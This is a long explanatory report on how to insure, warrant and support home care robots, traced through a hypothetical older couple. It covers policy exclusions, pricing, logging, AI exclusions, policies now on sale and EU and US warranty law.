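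The insurer can pass most of the cost of the extreme year to a reinsurer. If each claim costs $10,000, an invented figure, the bad update costs $20 million, compared with $1 million for an ordinary year. Suppose the insurer pays the first $3 million of any one event and the reinsurer pays the other $17 million. The reinsurer's expected cost is 1 percent of that, $170,000 a year, or $17 per robot. It would charge more, perhaps double, because it has to keep capital ready for a loss that may not come for decades. The contract has to define all claims from one faulty update as a single event. Otherwise the reinsurer could argue that there were 2,000 separate accidents of $10,000, each far below the $3 million threshold, and pay nothing.

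Making any one event smaller is better than capping what the insurer pays for it, because a cap would leave each family with only part of its claim. If the maker sends every update to 100 robots first and waits long enough for faults to appear, the bad update causes 100 claims instead of 2,000, and the standard deviation falls from about 200 to about 14. A maker that releases updates in stages and can quickly reverse them should therefore pay much less for accumulation than one that updates every robot overnight.

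### Features that should change the price

Weight and speed determine how hard a robot can hit someone. A robot of NEO's weight, about 30 kilograms, carries about 29 joules when it walks at 1.4 metres per second. Halving the speed cuts that to about 7 joules, because the energy depends on the square of the speed. Toppling releases far more, about 200 joules if the robot's centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, so a robot that lowers itself safely when its battery fails should cost less to insure than one that collapses. Even a soft, slow robot can break Peter's hip, though, because a light push at the wrong moment is enough to unbalance him.

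The price should be much higher if the robot lifts people. Staff interviewed for 三菱総合研究所 said that people had nearly fallen while getting onto a transfer aid, and that one aid had lost a screw. A robot that climbs stairs could also fall on someone below, so Joan might save money by agreeing to keep it on one floor.

Remote operation can raise or lower the price. An operator may recognise a danger that the software misses, but has a limited view that is sometimes delayed. At one Japanese facility, staff checking a monitor thought a resident was safely in bed when the resident was already walking or had fallen. An insurer should ask how long the delay is, how the company trains its operators, and what the robot does when the connection drops. It should rate Claire, who has a headset but no training, separately from the maker's staff.

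Inexperience matters for ordinary users too. Another facility had introduced a monitoring device about two weeks before a resident fell and broke a bone, and staff were still getting used to the buttons. This inexperience is a reason for insurers to charge more for the first few months, or to give a discount for supervised set-up.

A frail user is easier to injure and more expensive to treat, but safety tests may not reflect this. Lloyd's *Taking control* (2019), from the London insurance market, cites an expert who observed that tests of robots designed to work beside people tended to use adult men. A good result from such a test is therefore a weak reason to lower Joan's premium.

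For each feature, an insurer should adjust only the expected losses that the feature affects. If lifting triples the cost of serious injuries, Joan's premium rises to about $1,430. Tripling the whole premium would raise it to $3,000, as though lifting also tripled the chance of a privacy claim.

### Logs that establish the cause

An insurer can learn from its claims only if it knows what caused them. テクノエイド協会's *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, a collection of official Japanese reports, includes 22 accidents with mobility scooters, 17 of them fatal. Many involved only the rider. Investigators often could not identify the cause or were still looking for it, and a rider who survives an accident may not be able to explain it.

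Accidents that look the same can have different causes. 三菱総合研究所's *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021), a safety guide based on the Mitsubishi survey, describes three cases in which nobody heard an alarm. In the first, a visiting carer switched off a home sensor and forgot to turn it back on. In the second, a carer's pocket pressed the volume button on a phone. In the third, a sensor had never connected to its relay. The remedy and the person at fault are different in each case.

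| Question after an accident | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Who or what was controlling the robot? | Every change of control between software, company operator and relative |
| What did the robot do? | Position, speed, joint forces and touch-sensor readings before and after the accident |
| Had anything changed? | Software version, recent updates, settings, and who altered them |
| Why did nobody come? | When the robot detected the fall and sent the alarm, and when a phone received it and someone answered |
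| Could the robot have worked normally? | Battery level, fault warnings and connection status |
| How much use led up to the accident? | Hours switched on and hours near a person |

The headset's clock and the robot's clock have to agree. If the headset's is two minutes ahead, nobody can tell whether Claire took control before or after the collision. The log should also include sudden stops and other near misses, because they happen often enough to reveal a bad update before anyone is hurt.

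Little of this requires video, and storing less video reduces the risk of a privacy claim. But a motion log can't show that Peter fell because the robot startled him from across the room. Saving a short clip only when the robot detects a possible fall seems a reasonable compromise, if Joan, Peter's representative and the aide have agreed to it.

### Charging more for age or dementia

If Peter's frailty and dementia triple the expected cost of serious injuries and missed alarms, the premium rises from $1,000 to about $1,590. The insurer can argue that without this surcharge, healthier households would pay for Peter's risk, and some would drop their cover, leaving a group that is more expensive to insure. An argument against the surcharge is that Peter can't change his diagnosis, and that it falls on the families who most need help.

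An insurer could also mistakenly charge for falls that the robot doesn't cause. Roughly a quarter to a third of people over 65 fall each year, and people with dementia fall more often, with or without a robot. More falls mean more chances for a missed alarm. For collisions and trips, though, the insurer should charge only for the injuries that the robot adds, and no good data show how many more it adds for someone with dementia. The robot may prevent some injuries if it fetches things that Peter would otherwise climb on a chair to reach.

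This lack of data could become a legal problem. British law lets insurers take age and disability into account only if they have relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. German law requires them to follow recognised actuarial principles. General statistics might be enough, but they don't measure the robot's contribution to falls. EU law also forbids insurers to charge individual men and women different premiums, even though women break their hips more often.

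An insurer could instead ask whether Peter can step out of the way, or whether he gets up alone at night. Those answers reflect the risk more directly than a diagnosis does, and the family can act on some of them, for instance by keeping the robot parked after bedtime. Many people with dementia would still pay more.

The remaining option is to spread the extra $586 over all owners. If one in five lives with someone like Peter, this adds about $117 to each premium. When people buy their own policies, owners in healthier households can avoid the increase by choosing a cheaper insurer. They can't easily avoid it if the maker buys one policy for all its robots and includes the cost in the price. The maker then also has a reason to make the robot safer for people with dementia. This seems the fairer arrangement for a robot sold for care. It is harder to defend for a humanoid sold to do laundry,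 because most buyers would be paying for a use the maker never intended.

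## Writing the insurance policy

The $1,000 policy priced for Joan covers all six kinds of loss, including injuries to Peter. Her existing home policy would probably cover a visitor hurt by her carelessness with the robot, but not Peter's broken hip, a burnt-out motor or an aide to fill in during repairs. Insurers have begun to sell policies written for robots, mostly to businesses.

### What an American home policy leaves out

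Many American insurers use or adapt a standard form, Insurance Services Office's *Homeowners 3* (2021). Its liability part pays what Joan owes when an accident injures someone or damages their property, and it pays for her defence even if the claim is groundless. It excludes bodily injury "to you or an 'insured'". "You" includes a spouse who lives in the house, so Peter can't claim however careless Joan was. The exclusion also applies to any relative who lives with them, but not to an unrelated lodger. The form also provides a small medical benefit regardless of fault, but the only residents who can use it are household employees.

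The exclusion can hurt Joan too. If Peter sues the maker over his hip, the maker may argue that Joan chose an unsafe speed setting and should pay part of the damages. The form also excludes claims for a share of damages owed to an insured person, so Joan would have to pay her lawyer and any share of the damages herself.

Claire's home policy may be more useful to Peter than Joan's. Claire lives in another city, so her father isn't part of her household. If she carelessly drives the robot into him, a policy on the same form could pay him. The family may be more willing to claim against Claire once they know her insurer would pay.

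It is less clear whether the robot is a "motor vehicle", which the form defines as a land vehicle that is "self-propelled or capable of being self-propelled". A wheeled robot that carries trays might be one, but a humanoid is harder to call a vehicle. The form generally excludes motor vehicles, with exceptions for those "used solely to service a residence" and those "designed to assist the handicapped". Joan's robot tidies the house but also keeps Peter company, so an insurer could argue that it isn't used "solely" to service the residence. The second exception suits a robot built for disabled people better than a laundry robot that happens to help a disabled person. If the robot were a vehicle, the family would have one advantage, because Claire would probably count as an insured person when she used it in the house with Joan's consent.

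American insurers have a separate form for mobility vehicles, which PropertyCasualty360's *Motorized Vehicles for Handicapped Persons* (2025) analyses. The owner lists each vehicle with its own amount of insurance. An insurer could adapt the form for care robots, but it applies only to vehicles "used solely by an 'insured'". A robot that also takes instructions from an aide or a remote operator might not qualify.

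The home policy also excludes injuries connected with a business. Joan's unpaid care of Peter is not a business, and neither is a sideline that earned $5,000 or less in the year before the policy began. The threshold in the 2011 edition was $2,000, according to InsuranceXDate. If Joan charged a neighbour $500 a month to have the robot watch his mother, she would earn $6,000 a year and could lose her liability cover for any accident during that work.

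The aide is in a better position than Peter. Her agency's workers' compensation should pay for a work injury, and she can also claim against Joan if Joan was careless. But if the software alone was at fault, Joan owes her nothing, and Joan's insurer pays only to defend the claim.

The form covers damage to the robot itself only if the cause is on a list, which includes fire, theft and burst pipes but not falling downstairs or breaking down. The list also includes power surges, but not when they damage electronic components in appliances or computers, the parts of a robot that a surge is most likely to damage. Cover for the building is broader, so the policy might pay for a fitted worktop that the robot cracks but not for a television that it knocks over.

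If Joan rents her robot, she has another gap in her cover. The liability part excludes most damage to property that she rents or uses, so if the robot fell downstairs, she could owe the maker $20,000 and have to pay it herself.

The liability part of the standard form has no cyber exclusion, although an insurer can add one. If a hacker makes the robot hit a visitor and Joan is liable because she ignored warnings about her password, the policy could pay. It wouldn't pay for secret filming, because filming causes no bodily injury or property damage. It also wouldn't cover Claire's $1,680. The form covers extra living expenses only when damage makes the home "not fit to live in", and a home without its robot is still habitable.

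The standard form withdraws cover for intentionally concealing or misrepresenting an important fact. Nobody asked Joan about the purchase, so not mentioning it doesn't obviously count as either, but a false answer at renewal could.

### What a British home policy leaves out

British insurers write their own wordings, so a family has to read its own policy. Liability cover usually comes with contents insurance, and it commonly excludes injury to the policyholder and to relatives who live in the same home. Most policies also exclude liability for motorised vehicles, with exceptions for things like wheelchairs and garden machinery. The exceptions don't mention walking robots, and an insurer might argue either that such a robot is a vehicle or that it is an ordinary appliance. Policies also commonly exclude business use, and many insurers now exclude damage caused by computer viruses or hacking.

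Joan would also need to declare the robot because of its price. Lloyds Bank requires customers to list valuables worth between £2,000 and £40,000 each, and includes accidental damage only with its more expensive levels of cover (*How can you insure your gadgets?*). Homeprotect automatically covers gadgets worth less than £1,500, but customers must declare anything more expensive (*Gadget Insurance*). The policy would then cover a declared robot for theft, fire and perhaps accidents, but not for gradual deterioration. Bank of Scotland's policy booklet (2023) states that home insurance is not there to cover "wear and tear".

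British consumers don't have to volunteer information when they buy insurance, but they must take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions accurately. Many insurers also ask them to report important changes during the year. Joan would be wise to tell her insurer about the robot in writing and ask whether her liability cover includes it.

### Makers, care agencies and AI exclusions

A robot maker's product liability policy normally pays when the robot injures people or damages other property. It usually excludes repairs to the robot itself and the cost of a recall. A care agency needs general liability cover for ordinary accidents and professional liability cover for mistakes in giving care. Many professional and cyber policies cover only claims made during the policy year, so if a company closes and stops paying premiums, later victims may have no policy to claim on.

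The agency's policies can leave gaps between them. Suppose its aide leaves the robot in the wrong mode, and the robot doesn't respond to Peter's fall. The general liability insurer could call monitoring a professional service and refuse to pay. The professional liability insurer could blame a defective product, and the cyber insurer would probably point to its exclusion of bodily injury. In Insurance Business' *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*, Andrew Hill of the broker WTW advises brokers to start with what triggers each policy and what it excludes, since autonomous robots involve all of these kinds of cover.

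AI exclusions could widen the gap. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, introduced optional exclusions for American business liability policies from January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and publishing offences, such as defamation, that arise out of generative AI, meaning a trained model that creates text, images, code or other responses. Another removes cover only for the publishing offences, and a third applies to products and completed work. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for management and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Most states require insurers to file such exclusions with the regulator, and regulators have approved AI exclusions.

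Under Verisk's definition, the language model that talks to Peter is plainly generative AI, but a model that turns camera images into arm movements is harder to classify. If a robot misunderstands a spoken instruction, drops a pan and injures someone, an insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the language model. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so the exclusion might apply even when an aide's carelessness was the main cause.

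Insurers defend AI exclusions by saying they can't yet price a fault that may reach thousands of customers in one night. An exclusion is reasonable for a law firm that uses a chatbot and can buy separate AI cover, but it could remove most of what a robot maker bought its policy for. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* warns that an AI exclusion can leave a business with no cover for a robot accident while the hardware maker, the AI supplier and the operator dispute whose failure caused it. A family that relies on an agency should ask it to confirm in writing that its policies cover injuries involving the robot.

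### Robot policies on sale

The product closest to Joan's needs is British. *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover* (Simms, 2026) reports that the insurer Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux launched cover for domestic humanoids in October. The policy pays for damage to the robot, theft, sudden damage to the home and injuries for which the owner is liable. It also pays for someone to recover the robot or disable it safely after a sudden malfunction, which would be useful if a 30-kilogram machine stopped across the bathroom door.

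According to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026), Adrian Flux offers the cover through its home insurance, and domestic robots are expected to start reaching British households in 2027. The policy is on sale before most of its likely customers own a robot. A buyer should check whether "personal liability" includes people who live in the house, because the usual British exclusion would leave out residents such as Peter.

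Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire's Japanese policy is for companies (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*). It covers robots that move autonomously and is meant to make companies less reluctant to adopt them (이, 2026, *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*). Besides repairs and claims by other people, it pays the wages of replacement workers or the rent of a substitute robot, according to PYMNTS. A household version of that benefit would pay for Claire's aide.

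Chinese insurers started earlier. *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, 2025) reports that PICC covers system crashes caused by cyberattacks and faulty algorithms, which other insurers often exclude. Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* adds that PICC combines damage to the robot with liability to other people, and that Ping An sells separate cover for operating, producing and developing robots. (Re)in Asia describes a CPIC policy that covers damage and liability from production to leasing and use.

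eHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that a university business incubator in Hubei, China, insured two 60-kilogram humanoids for about 5,000 yuan ($707) each, with compensation of up to 500,000 yuan (about $71,000) over a year. That limit would cover one $60,000 hip fracture but not two. The premium is a poor guide to what a household would pay, because the robots are for university and company testing, where falls and collisions are frequent but frail people are presumably rare.

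| Policy | Buyer | Losses covered | Price, limit or term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine HCC and Adrian Flux, UK | Households | Robot damage and theft, damage to the home, liability, recovery after a malfunction | Sold with home insurance |
| Tokio Marine & Nichido, Japan | Companies | Repairs, liability, replacement workers or a substitute robot | About 20% above ordinary industrial cover |
| CPIC, China | Businesses that make, sell, lease or use robots | Robot damage, liability, property loss | By the day, week or month |
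| PICC, China | Mainly businesses | Robot damage and liability, including cyber incidents | — |
| Ping An, China | Businesses | Losses in operation, production and development | — |
| Policy bought in Hubei, China | A business incubator | Damage | About 5,000 yuan per robot; up to 500,000 yuan in a year |

News reports on these policies mention few of the coverage limits and almost none of the exclusions, so they don't give enough detail to choose between policies. Chinese policies may soon become easier to compare. (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* (2026) describes work on standard wording as insurers struggle with fast-changing technology, few past claims and disputes over fault.

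Insurers in Hong Kong are matching cover to where a robot works. Lisay (2026), in *Zurich, YAS launch embedded robotics insurance in Hong Kong*, reports that Zurich and YAS, a local insurance company, sell cover for corporate robots and treat a shopping mall as a different risk from a construction site. YAS's *The reserve layer for a fleet of autonomous robots* describes an extra layer above Zurich's cover for 100 security robots, meant for failures such as a faulty update that stops the whole fleet or a robot that chooses a harmful route. This is a vendor's description of a pilot, but the extra layer addresses risks that ordinary single-machine policies tend to omit.

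### Who the policy insures and when it pays

A care-robot policy should insure Joan, Peter and anyone who uses the robot with Joan's permission, including Claire. An insurer generally can't recover money from a person it insures, so naming Claire protects her as well as her father. A long list of insured people might let untrained people drive the robot at the insurer's expense, but the insurer could cover remote driving only after Claire has completed the maker's training.

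The maker's remote operators should not be on the list. If they were, the insurer would lose its right to recover from the people most able to prevent an accident, and owners would pay for a company's carelessness. The policy should still pay Peter when a company operator hurts him, and the insurer can then claim from the operator's employer. The same should apply when a hacker takes control, although the insurer is unlikely to find the hacker.

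The agency's liability policy should pay first for the aide. Covering her under Joan's policy as well would be kind but would probably subsidise the agency.

The definition of the insured event needs more care. A narrow clause might pay only when the moving robot touches someone. That is easy to check against a motion log, but it excludes Peter's fall if the robot startles him from a metre away, or parks itself on the landing where he later trips. A clause covering any injury "involving" the robot would pay for falls that merely happened nearby. A middle version could read:

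> We pay for injury caused by the robot's movement, by something it dropped, or by an obstruction it created.

This wording includes the landing if the robot parked itself there, but not if Joan put it there while it was switched off. Proving that Peter was startled would still be difficult.

The policy should pay for accidents that happen during the policy year, even if the family doesn't claim until later. Insurers dislike this because they have to keep money aside for years. But a policy that paid only for claims made while it was in force would leave Peter without cover if Joan cancelled it before his injury became apparent.

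Joan's home policy can also delay payment. The standard American form pays only after other valid insurance has paid. If the robot policy had the same clause, each insurer could wait for the other, so the robot policy should state that it pays first.

### Injuries to people in the household

One simple way to cover Peter is to delete the household exclusion from the liability part, but he would still have to show that Joan or Claire was legally responsible. If a software update caused the collision, neither of them may have done anything wrong, in which case he would get nothing.

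A separate accident benefit would work better. The insurer would pay Peter's medical and care costs, up to a limit, whenever the robot injured him, regardless of who was at fault. He would not have to sue his wife, and the insurer could pay within weeks.

To guard against false claims, the insurer could require the family to report an injury promptly and share the motion log. The insurer shouldn't be able to refuse payment because the maker won't hand over the log, since Joan has no control over that.

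Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, generally pays only after accident insurance that covers medical bills, so part of Peter's benefit would replace money that Medicare would have spent anyway. In Britain, the National Health Service would treat his hip without charge, and the family's loss would mostly be the cost of care afterwards. An insurer could offer a cheaper benefit that pays only for home care, equipment and other costs that health insurance leaves to the family, which would probably be better value for many older couples.

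### Missed alarms and psychological harm

A clause for missed alarms should cover only the extra harm caused by the delay. It should apply only if the maker advertised fall detection and the detector was switched on. It should not apply if the alert reached Joan's phone and she slept through it, because the robot worked as intended.

Insurers may worry that they are guaranteeing a product with a known error rate. Suppose a detector misses one fall in twenty and Peter falls twice a year. The detector will miss an average of 0.1 falls a year. Joan's premium is based on only 0.002 harmful missed alarms a year, which is correct only if about one miss in fifty leads to serious extra harm. That rate may be realistic while Joan sleeps in the next room, but it would be much too low for someone living alone. An insurer should therefore ask who else is in the house at night.

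Doctors will often disagree about how much harm the delay did. The policy could avoid this dispute by paying a fixed sum for each hour on the floor, but someone with kidney failure might then receive the same as someone who only got cold. It seems fairer for the insurer to presume that complications of lying on the floor resulted from the missed alarm unless it can show otherwise.

Psychological harm is the hardest loss to define. Hogan Lovells' *Future of Insurance Podcast Episode 1*, an interview with the designer of a companion robot called Maah, covers emotional dependency, but insurers have no accepted way to measure it. Requiring a diagnosed disorder excludes claims for ordinary sadness, but also excludes people like Peter, whose dementia makes it hard to say why he has stopped eating.

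Paying for a few services may do more good than paying a large sum for distress. The insurer could pay for several visits by a dementia nurse after the robot leaves, and for a technician to transfer the robot's voice, settings and memory of Peter to a replacement. This would cost the insurer less, and it wouldn't have to decide how much money Peter's grief is worth. These services would be far too little for a family whose relative becomes seriously ill, so the policy should also cover diagnosed illness up to a separate limit.

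### Updates, alterations and limits

Insurers will want to refuse claims when the owner skips an update or changes the robot. They have a good reason, because an owner with full cover may otherwise not bother to install updates. But Joan can't tell an important update from a cosmetic one, and an update may itself cause the accident.

A robot policy could start from the British law on automated vehicles, which penalises only people who knew, or should have known, that a missing update was critical to safety. The policy could require the maker to label such updates plainly and give Joan 14 days to install them. If she didn't, the insurer could reduce payment for damage to the robot, but only if it showed that the missing update contributed to the loss. It would still pay Peter and any visitor. Under a similar British rule for many policy conditions, an insurer can't rely on a breach that could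 not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred.

Alterations need a different rule, because Joan chooses them. The policy could exclude damage to a robot whose speed limit or touch sensors she has disabled, but allow add-ons that the maker approves. A maker might approve only its own expensive accessories, so the insurer could publish its own list of approved add-ons.

Reasonable starting limits would be $300,000 for injuries to outsiders, $100,000 for each injured household member, and the replacement value for the robot itself. American home policies often start at $100,000 of liability cover. A hip fracture costing $60,000 would use up most of that if the victim also needed months of care. A limit per accident is better for families than an annual limit, because the full limit would still be available for a second accident.

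### Recovering the money from the maker

The insurer should pay the family first and keep its right to recover the money from the robot's maker. If the same update injured 40 people in different homes, one insurer could combine the evidence, which no single family could afford to do.

Makers that sell insurance with their robots will probably ask the insurer to waive this right. A waiver makes the policy cheaper to arrange and avoids a lawsuit between business partners. It also gives the maker less reason to prevent accidents, unless the maker's own premium rises after each claim. An insurer should agree to a waiver only if the maker pays the premium and the premium depends on the maker's accident record.

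Joan could waive the right by accident. Standard American home policies commonly let customers waive claims against someone in writing before a loss, and the terms she accepted when she set up the robot may contain such a waiver. The insurer should read those terms before it sets the price, since it can't expect Joan to have read them.

### Paying for human care while the robot is away

For many families, the most useful addition would be a daily benefit for human care. Joan's policy could pay $120 a day, enough for four hours of an aide at $30 an hour, after a two-day wait. If a repair took two weeks, she would receive $1,440. The two-day wait would save her about $43 a year compared with cover from the first day, based on the figures behind her premium.

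Such a benefit would make it easier to send a faulty robot for repair. Without it, Joan might keep using a robot that had started to stumble, because she couldn't manage Peter alone. The main argument against the benefit is that the maker controls how long repairs take and would have less reason to hurry. A warranty or repair plan could make the maker bear the cost of delays, and the insurer could recover what it had paid from a maker that had promised a faster repair.

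Outages are a bigger problem. If a maker's online service failed for 30 days after the waiting period and 10,000 insured households each claimed $120 a day, the insurer would owe $36 million but would have collected $10 million in premiums, at $1,000 per household. The insurer could limit the benefit to seven days when an outage affects many robots, and buy reinsurance for that shorter period. Because this limit reduces cover, the policy should state it on the first page.

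Cash is also useless if no aide is available. The insurer should offer to find one, preferably from the agency Peter already knows. A substitute robot might suit a household that needs the laundry done, but an unfamiliar machine could frighten Peter.

### The two accidents under each policy

Suppose Joan and Peter live in the United States and have a home policy on the standard form. The new update makes the robot turn too fast, and the robot breaks Peter's hip, at a cost of $60,000. The robot also topples and needs $3,000 of repairs, which take two weeks.

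The home policy pays nothing because Peter is an insured person, the robot's fall isn't a listed cause of damage, and the house is still fit to live in. He can sue the maker and wait for the outcome. Under the drafted policy, the insurer pays the $60,000, though some of it may replace money Medicare would have paid. It also pays $2,500 for the repair, after a $500 deductible, and $1,440 for an aide. The total is $63,940, which the insurer can try to recover from the maker.

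The other accident is Peter's undetected fall. Treatment costs $8,000 for his wrist and $22,000 for the kidney damage from lying on the floor. The home policy again pays nothing. The drafted policy pays the $22,000, unless the insurer can show that some of the damage would have happened before help could arrive. It doesn't pay for the wrist, because Peter would have broken it with or without a robot.

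| What happens | Ordinary home policy | Drafted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Software breaks Peter's hip | Nothing | $63,940, including repairs and an aide |
| Claire breaks his hip while driving | Nothing from Joan's policy; Claire's may pay if she was careless | The same $63,940, with no claim against Claire |
| A company operator breaks his hip | Nothing | The same $63,940, then a claim against the operator's employer |
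| The robot misses his fall | Nothing | Up to $22,000, but not the $8,000 for his wrist |
| The maker asks Joan to share the damages it owes Peter | No payment and no lawyer | Her share and her defence, if the liability part omits the household exclusion |

The last row is a reason to give Peter an accident benefit and also remove the household exclusion. The benefit pays him quickly, and removing the exclusion protects Joan if he or the insurer later pursues the maker. An insurer that finds doing both too risky should keep the accident benefit and at least pay for Joan's lawyer.

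## Writing the warranty and the support contract

Joan's insurance doesn't pay for a motor that wears out or keep the maker's servers running. She needs a warranty for the motor and a support contract for updates and online services. The law already gives buyers some of this protection, though far more in the European Union than in the United States.

### What EU law gives the buyer

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771*, the seller is liable for any fault that existed at delivery and appears within two years. If the fault appears in the first year, the law presumes that it existed at delivery, and countries can extend this presumption to two years. The buyer can choose between repair and replacement unless the chosen option is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If the seller refuses, takes too long or fails to fix the robot, the buyer can claim part of the price back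 or, unless the fault is minor, cancel the sale. An agreement signed before the buyer reports the fault cannot remove these rights.

The directive also covers the online service if the robot can't perform its functions without it. When it is unclear whether the service was part of the sale, the law presumes that it was, even if another company provides it. The seller is liable for a continuous service included in the sale for two years, or longer if the contract says so, and has to prove that the service worked properly. So if the servers shut down after 18 months, Joan could cancel the sale and reclaim the $20,000, although national law may reduce the refund because the robot has lost value. After 30 months, she would have a much weaker case unless the contract had promised a longer service.

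The seller must also supply the updates that keep the robot working as promised, including security updates. For a continuous service, this duty lasts as long as the seller's liability for the service. For software supplied once, it lasts as long as a buyer may reasonably expect, which Joan could argue is well over two years for a $20,000 machine. A seller can promise less only if it tells her specifically about the shortfall and she accepts it expressly and separately, so a line in the terms of sale is not enough.

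All these duties fall on the seller, even though only the maker can write the updates. This matters most when the maker goes bankrupt. If Joan had bought the robot from a department store, she could still claim against the store, which would bear the loss if it couldn't recover the money from the maker. But she bought it from the maker's own online shop, so she would have no separate seller to claim against.

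Repairs must not cause the buyer significant inconvenience, given why the buyer needed the goods. Joan should therefore tell the seller about Peter's dementia before she buys. The seller may lend her another robot during a repair but doesn't have to. The directive leaves claims for losses such as Claire's $1,680 to national law.

Directive 2024/1799, the EU's repair directive, has improved these rights since 31 July 2026. If the seller repairs a robot under the guarantee, the liability period is extended once, by 12 months. The directive also requires makers of certain products, such as washing machines and phones, to offer repairs at a reasonable price after the guarantee ends. Care robots are not on that list, so if a motor fails in the fourth year, Joan will have to pay for the repair unless the maker has promised otherwise.

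From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to fix security weaknesses for at least five years, unless they expect the product to have a shorter life. They will also have to state at the time of sale the month and year in which support ends. But a maker could comply with the Act by sending security fixes even if the robot's speech has stopped working. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules.

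A subscriber has fewer of these rights, because the sales directive applies only when ownership passes to the consumer. If Joan paid $499 a month instead, national rental law and the EU's separate rules on digital services would apply. In Britain, a buyer can claim over faulty goods for up to six years, or five in Scotland, but after the first six months the buyer normally has to prove that the fault existed at delivery.

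### Full and limited warranties in the United States

American sales law implies a promise that goods from a professional seller are fit for their ordinary use. In most states, a seller can cancel that promise by selling the goods "as is", which may leave the buyer with little protection. Under its *Warranty Policy*, for example, Robostore, an American distributor of Unitree robots, gives no warranty of its own, refers customers to the manufacturer and guarantees neither the outcome nor the repair time.

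Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975, a company that gives a written warranty must label it "full" or "limited" and can't cancel the implied warranty. The Act doesn't require anyone to give a written warranty.

| | Full warranty | Limited warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Free and within a reasonable time | The maker may charge for labour or shipping |
| Repeated failure | Refund or replacement, at the buyer's choice | Whatever the warranty promises |
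| Implied promise | The maker can't shorten it | The maker can usually limit it to the length of the warranty |
| Later owners | Covered while the warranty lasts | The maker may cover only the first buyer |

Most makers of electronics choose a limited warranty. Neato Robotics' *Limited manufacturer's warranty* (2025) gives the original purchaser of a robot vacuum cleaner one year of coverage, or two in Europe, and six months for batteries. Even a full warranty can exclude later owners if the maker words it to last only "as long as the first buyer owns the robot".

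Peter isn't the buyer, but most states let a member of the buyer's household rely on the implied promise if a faulty product physically injures them. That right doesn't help Peter get the robot repaired.

American law is weakest on support. The implied promise covers the robot's condition when Joan bought it, so a shutdown two years later may not break it. She could argue that the seller deceived her by not disclosing how long the robot would work. In November 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission checked the web pages of 184 connected products and couldn't find how long 163 of them would receive software updates. So an American buyer needs a written end date for support even more than a European buyer does.

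### What makers promise in their own terms

NEO's three-year warranty is long for a consumer robot, and SlashGear reports that buyers don't need a subscription. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) leave the details of the warranty to a later contract. They state that the specifications on the website are not a warranty, and they cap 1X's liability at the $200 deposit. The robot is for personal, domestic use, and the customer may not resell it. 1X can transfer the agreement freely, but the customer needs 1X's consent to do so. In the EU, much of this would not bind a consumer, because a maker's advertising counts towards what the buyer may expect.

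On its product page, 1X rates the tendon drives that move NEO's joints for two million cycles at normal load and lists a one-day service replacement. If a busy joint moved 2,000 times a day, an invented figure, it would reach that limit after 1,000 days, about three months before the warranty ended. If the drive then failed, a free replacement would depend on whether the contract called that a defect or ordinary wear.

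Unitree's *Terms & Policies* exclude far more. The free warranty doesn't cover damage from a fall on level ground, a collision with a person or object in a "complex environment", walking on glass or other slippery surfaces, or Wi-Fi interference. Most of these can happen in an ordinary kitchen. The buyer pays the postage first, and Unitree then tests the robot and decides who was responsible. The general terms include no warranty length and nothing about transfer to a new owner.

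Unitree also voids the warranty if the owner opens the shell without permission. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned other companies that refusing cover merely because a customer opened a device can break the law. But being allowed to open the robot helps little if the owner can't get parts. iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* found that Unitree's robot dog is fairly modular but that spare parts are hard to find.

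According to Sony's *Warranty card and follow-up services*, the Japanese warranty for its robot dog aibo lasts just 30 days and is valid only in Japan. Owners then pay for repairs, but Sony keeps essential parts for seven years after it discontinues the product. It doesn't compensate owners for lost data. Sony's repair terms, *aibo 修理規約*, limit repairs to robots sold in Japan and customers who are in the country.

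Under Sony's *法人等のお客様向け aibo ケアサポート利用規約*, corporate customers such as care homes who join the aibo support plan get half-price repairs and standard inspections, with no limit on the number, but no discount on shipping. They can't join after buying the robot, which protects Sony from customers who would wait for the first breakdown to sign up.

Under Sony's *Transferring aibo*, an owner must reset the robot before passing it on, and its online and support plans must already have expired. The new owner therefore gets the robot without its memories and can't use any months the previous owner paid for.

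The end of aibo production is now testing Sony's support commitments. In June, CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy aibo* (2026) reported that Sony would stop selling the current model when stock ran out but would continue technical support, parts and cloud plans. By November, the robots had sold out and were no longer in production, according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). Seven years of parts would last until about 2033. Sony also repairs aibos that owners donate and rehomes them in hospitals and other facilities.

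Other companion robots depend on servers to varying degrees. PARO, the robotic seal, has no online service, so its maker's closure would affect only repairs. Lovot, a wheeled Japanese companion from GROOVE X, does much of its computing on board, but the company sells it with a monthly plan that combines software and repair cover. ElliQ needs the internet for conversation, and Intuition Robotics launched it in 2022 as a lease with a monthly subscription.

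NEO is probably somewhere in between. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes on-board computing for perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions, but help from a remote operator would end if the company closed.

### When a repair plan is insurance

Whether a repair plan counts as insurance depends on what the provider promises, not on its name. SoftBank Robotics' three-year plan for the humanoid robot Pepper, set out in *Pepper for Home 基本プラン 利用規約*, combines cloud speech and AI with a repair package. The company calls this package an "insurance pack", although it only reduces the price of repairs.

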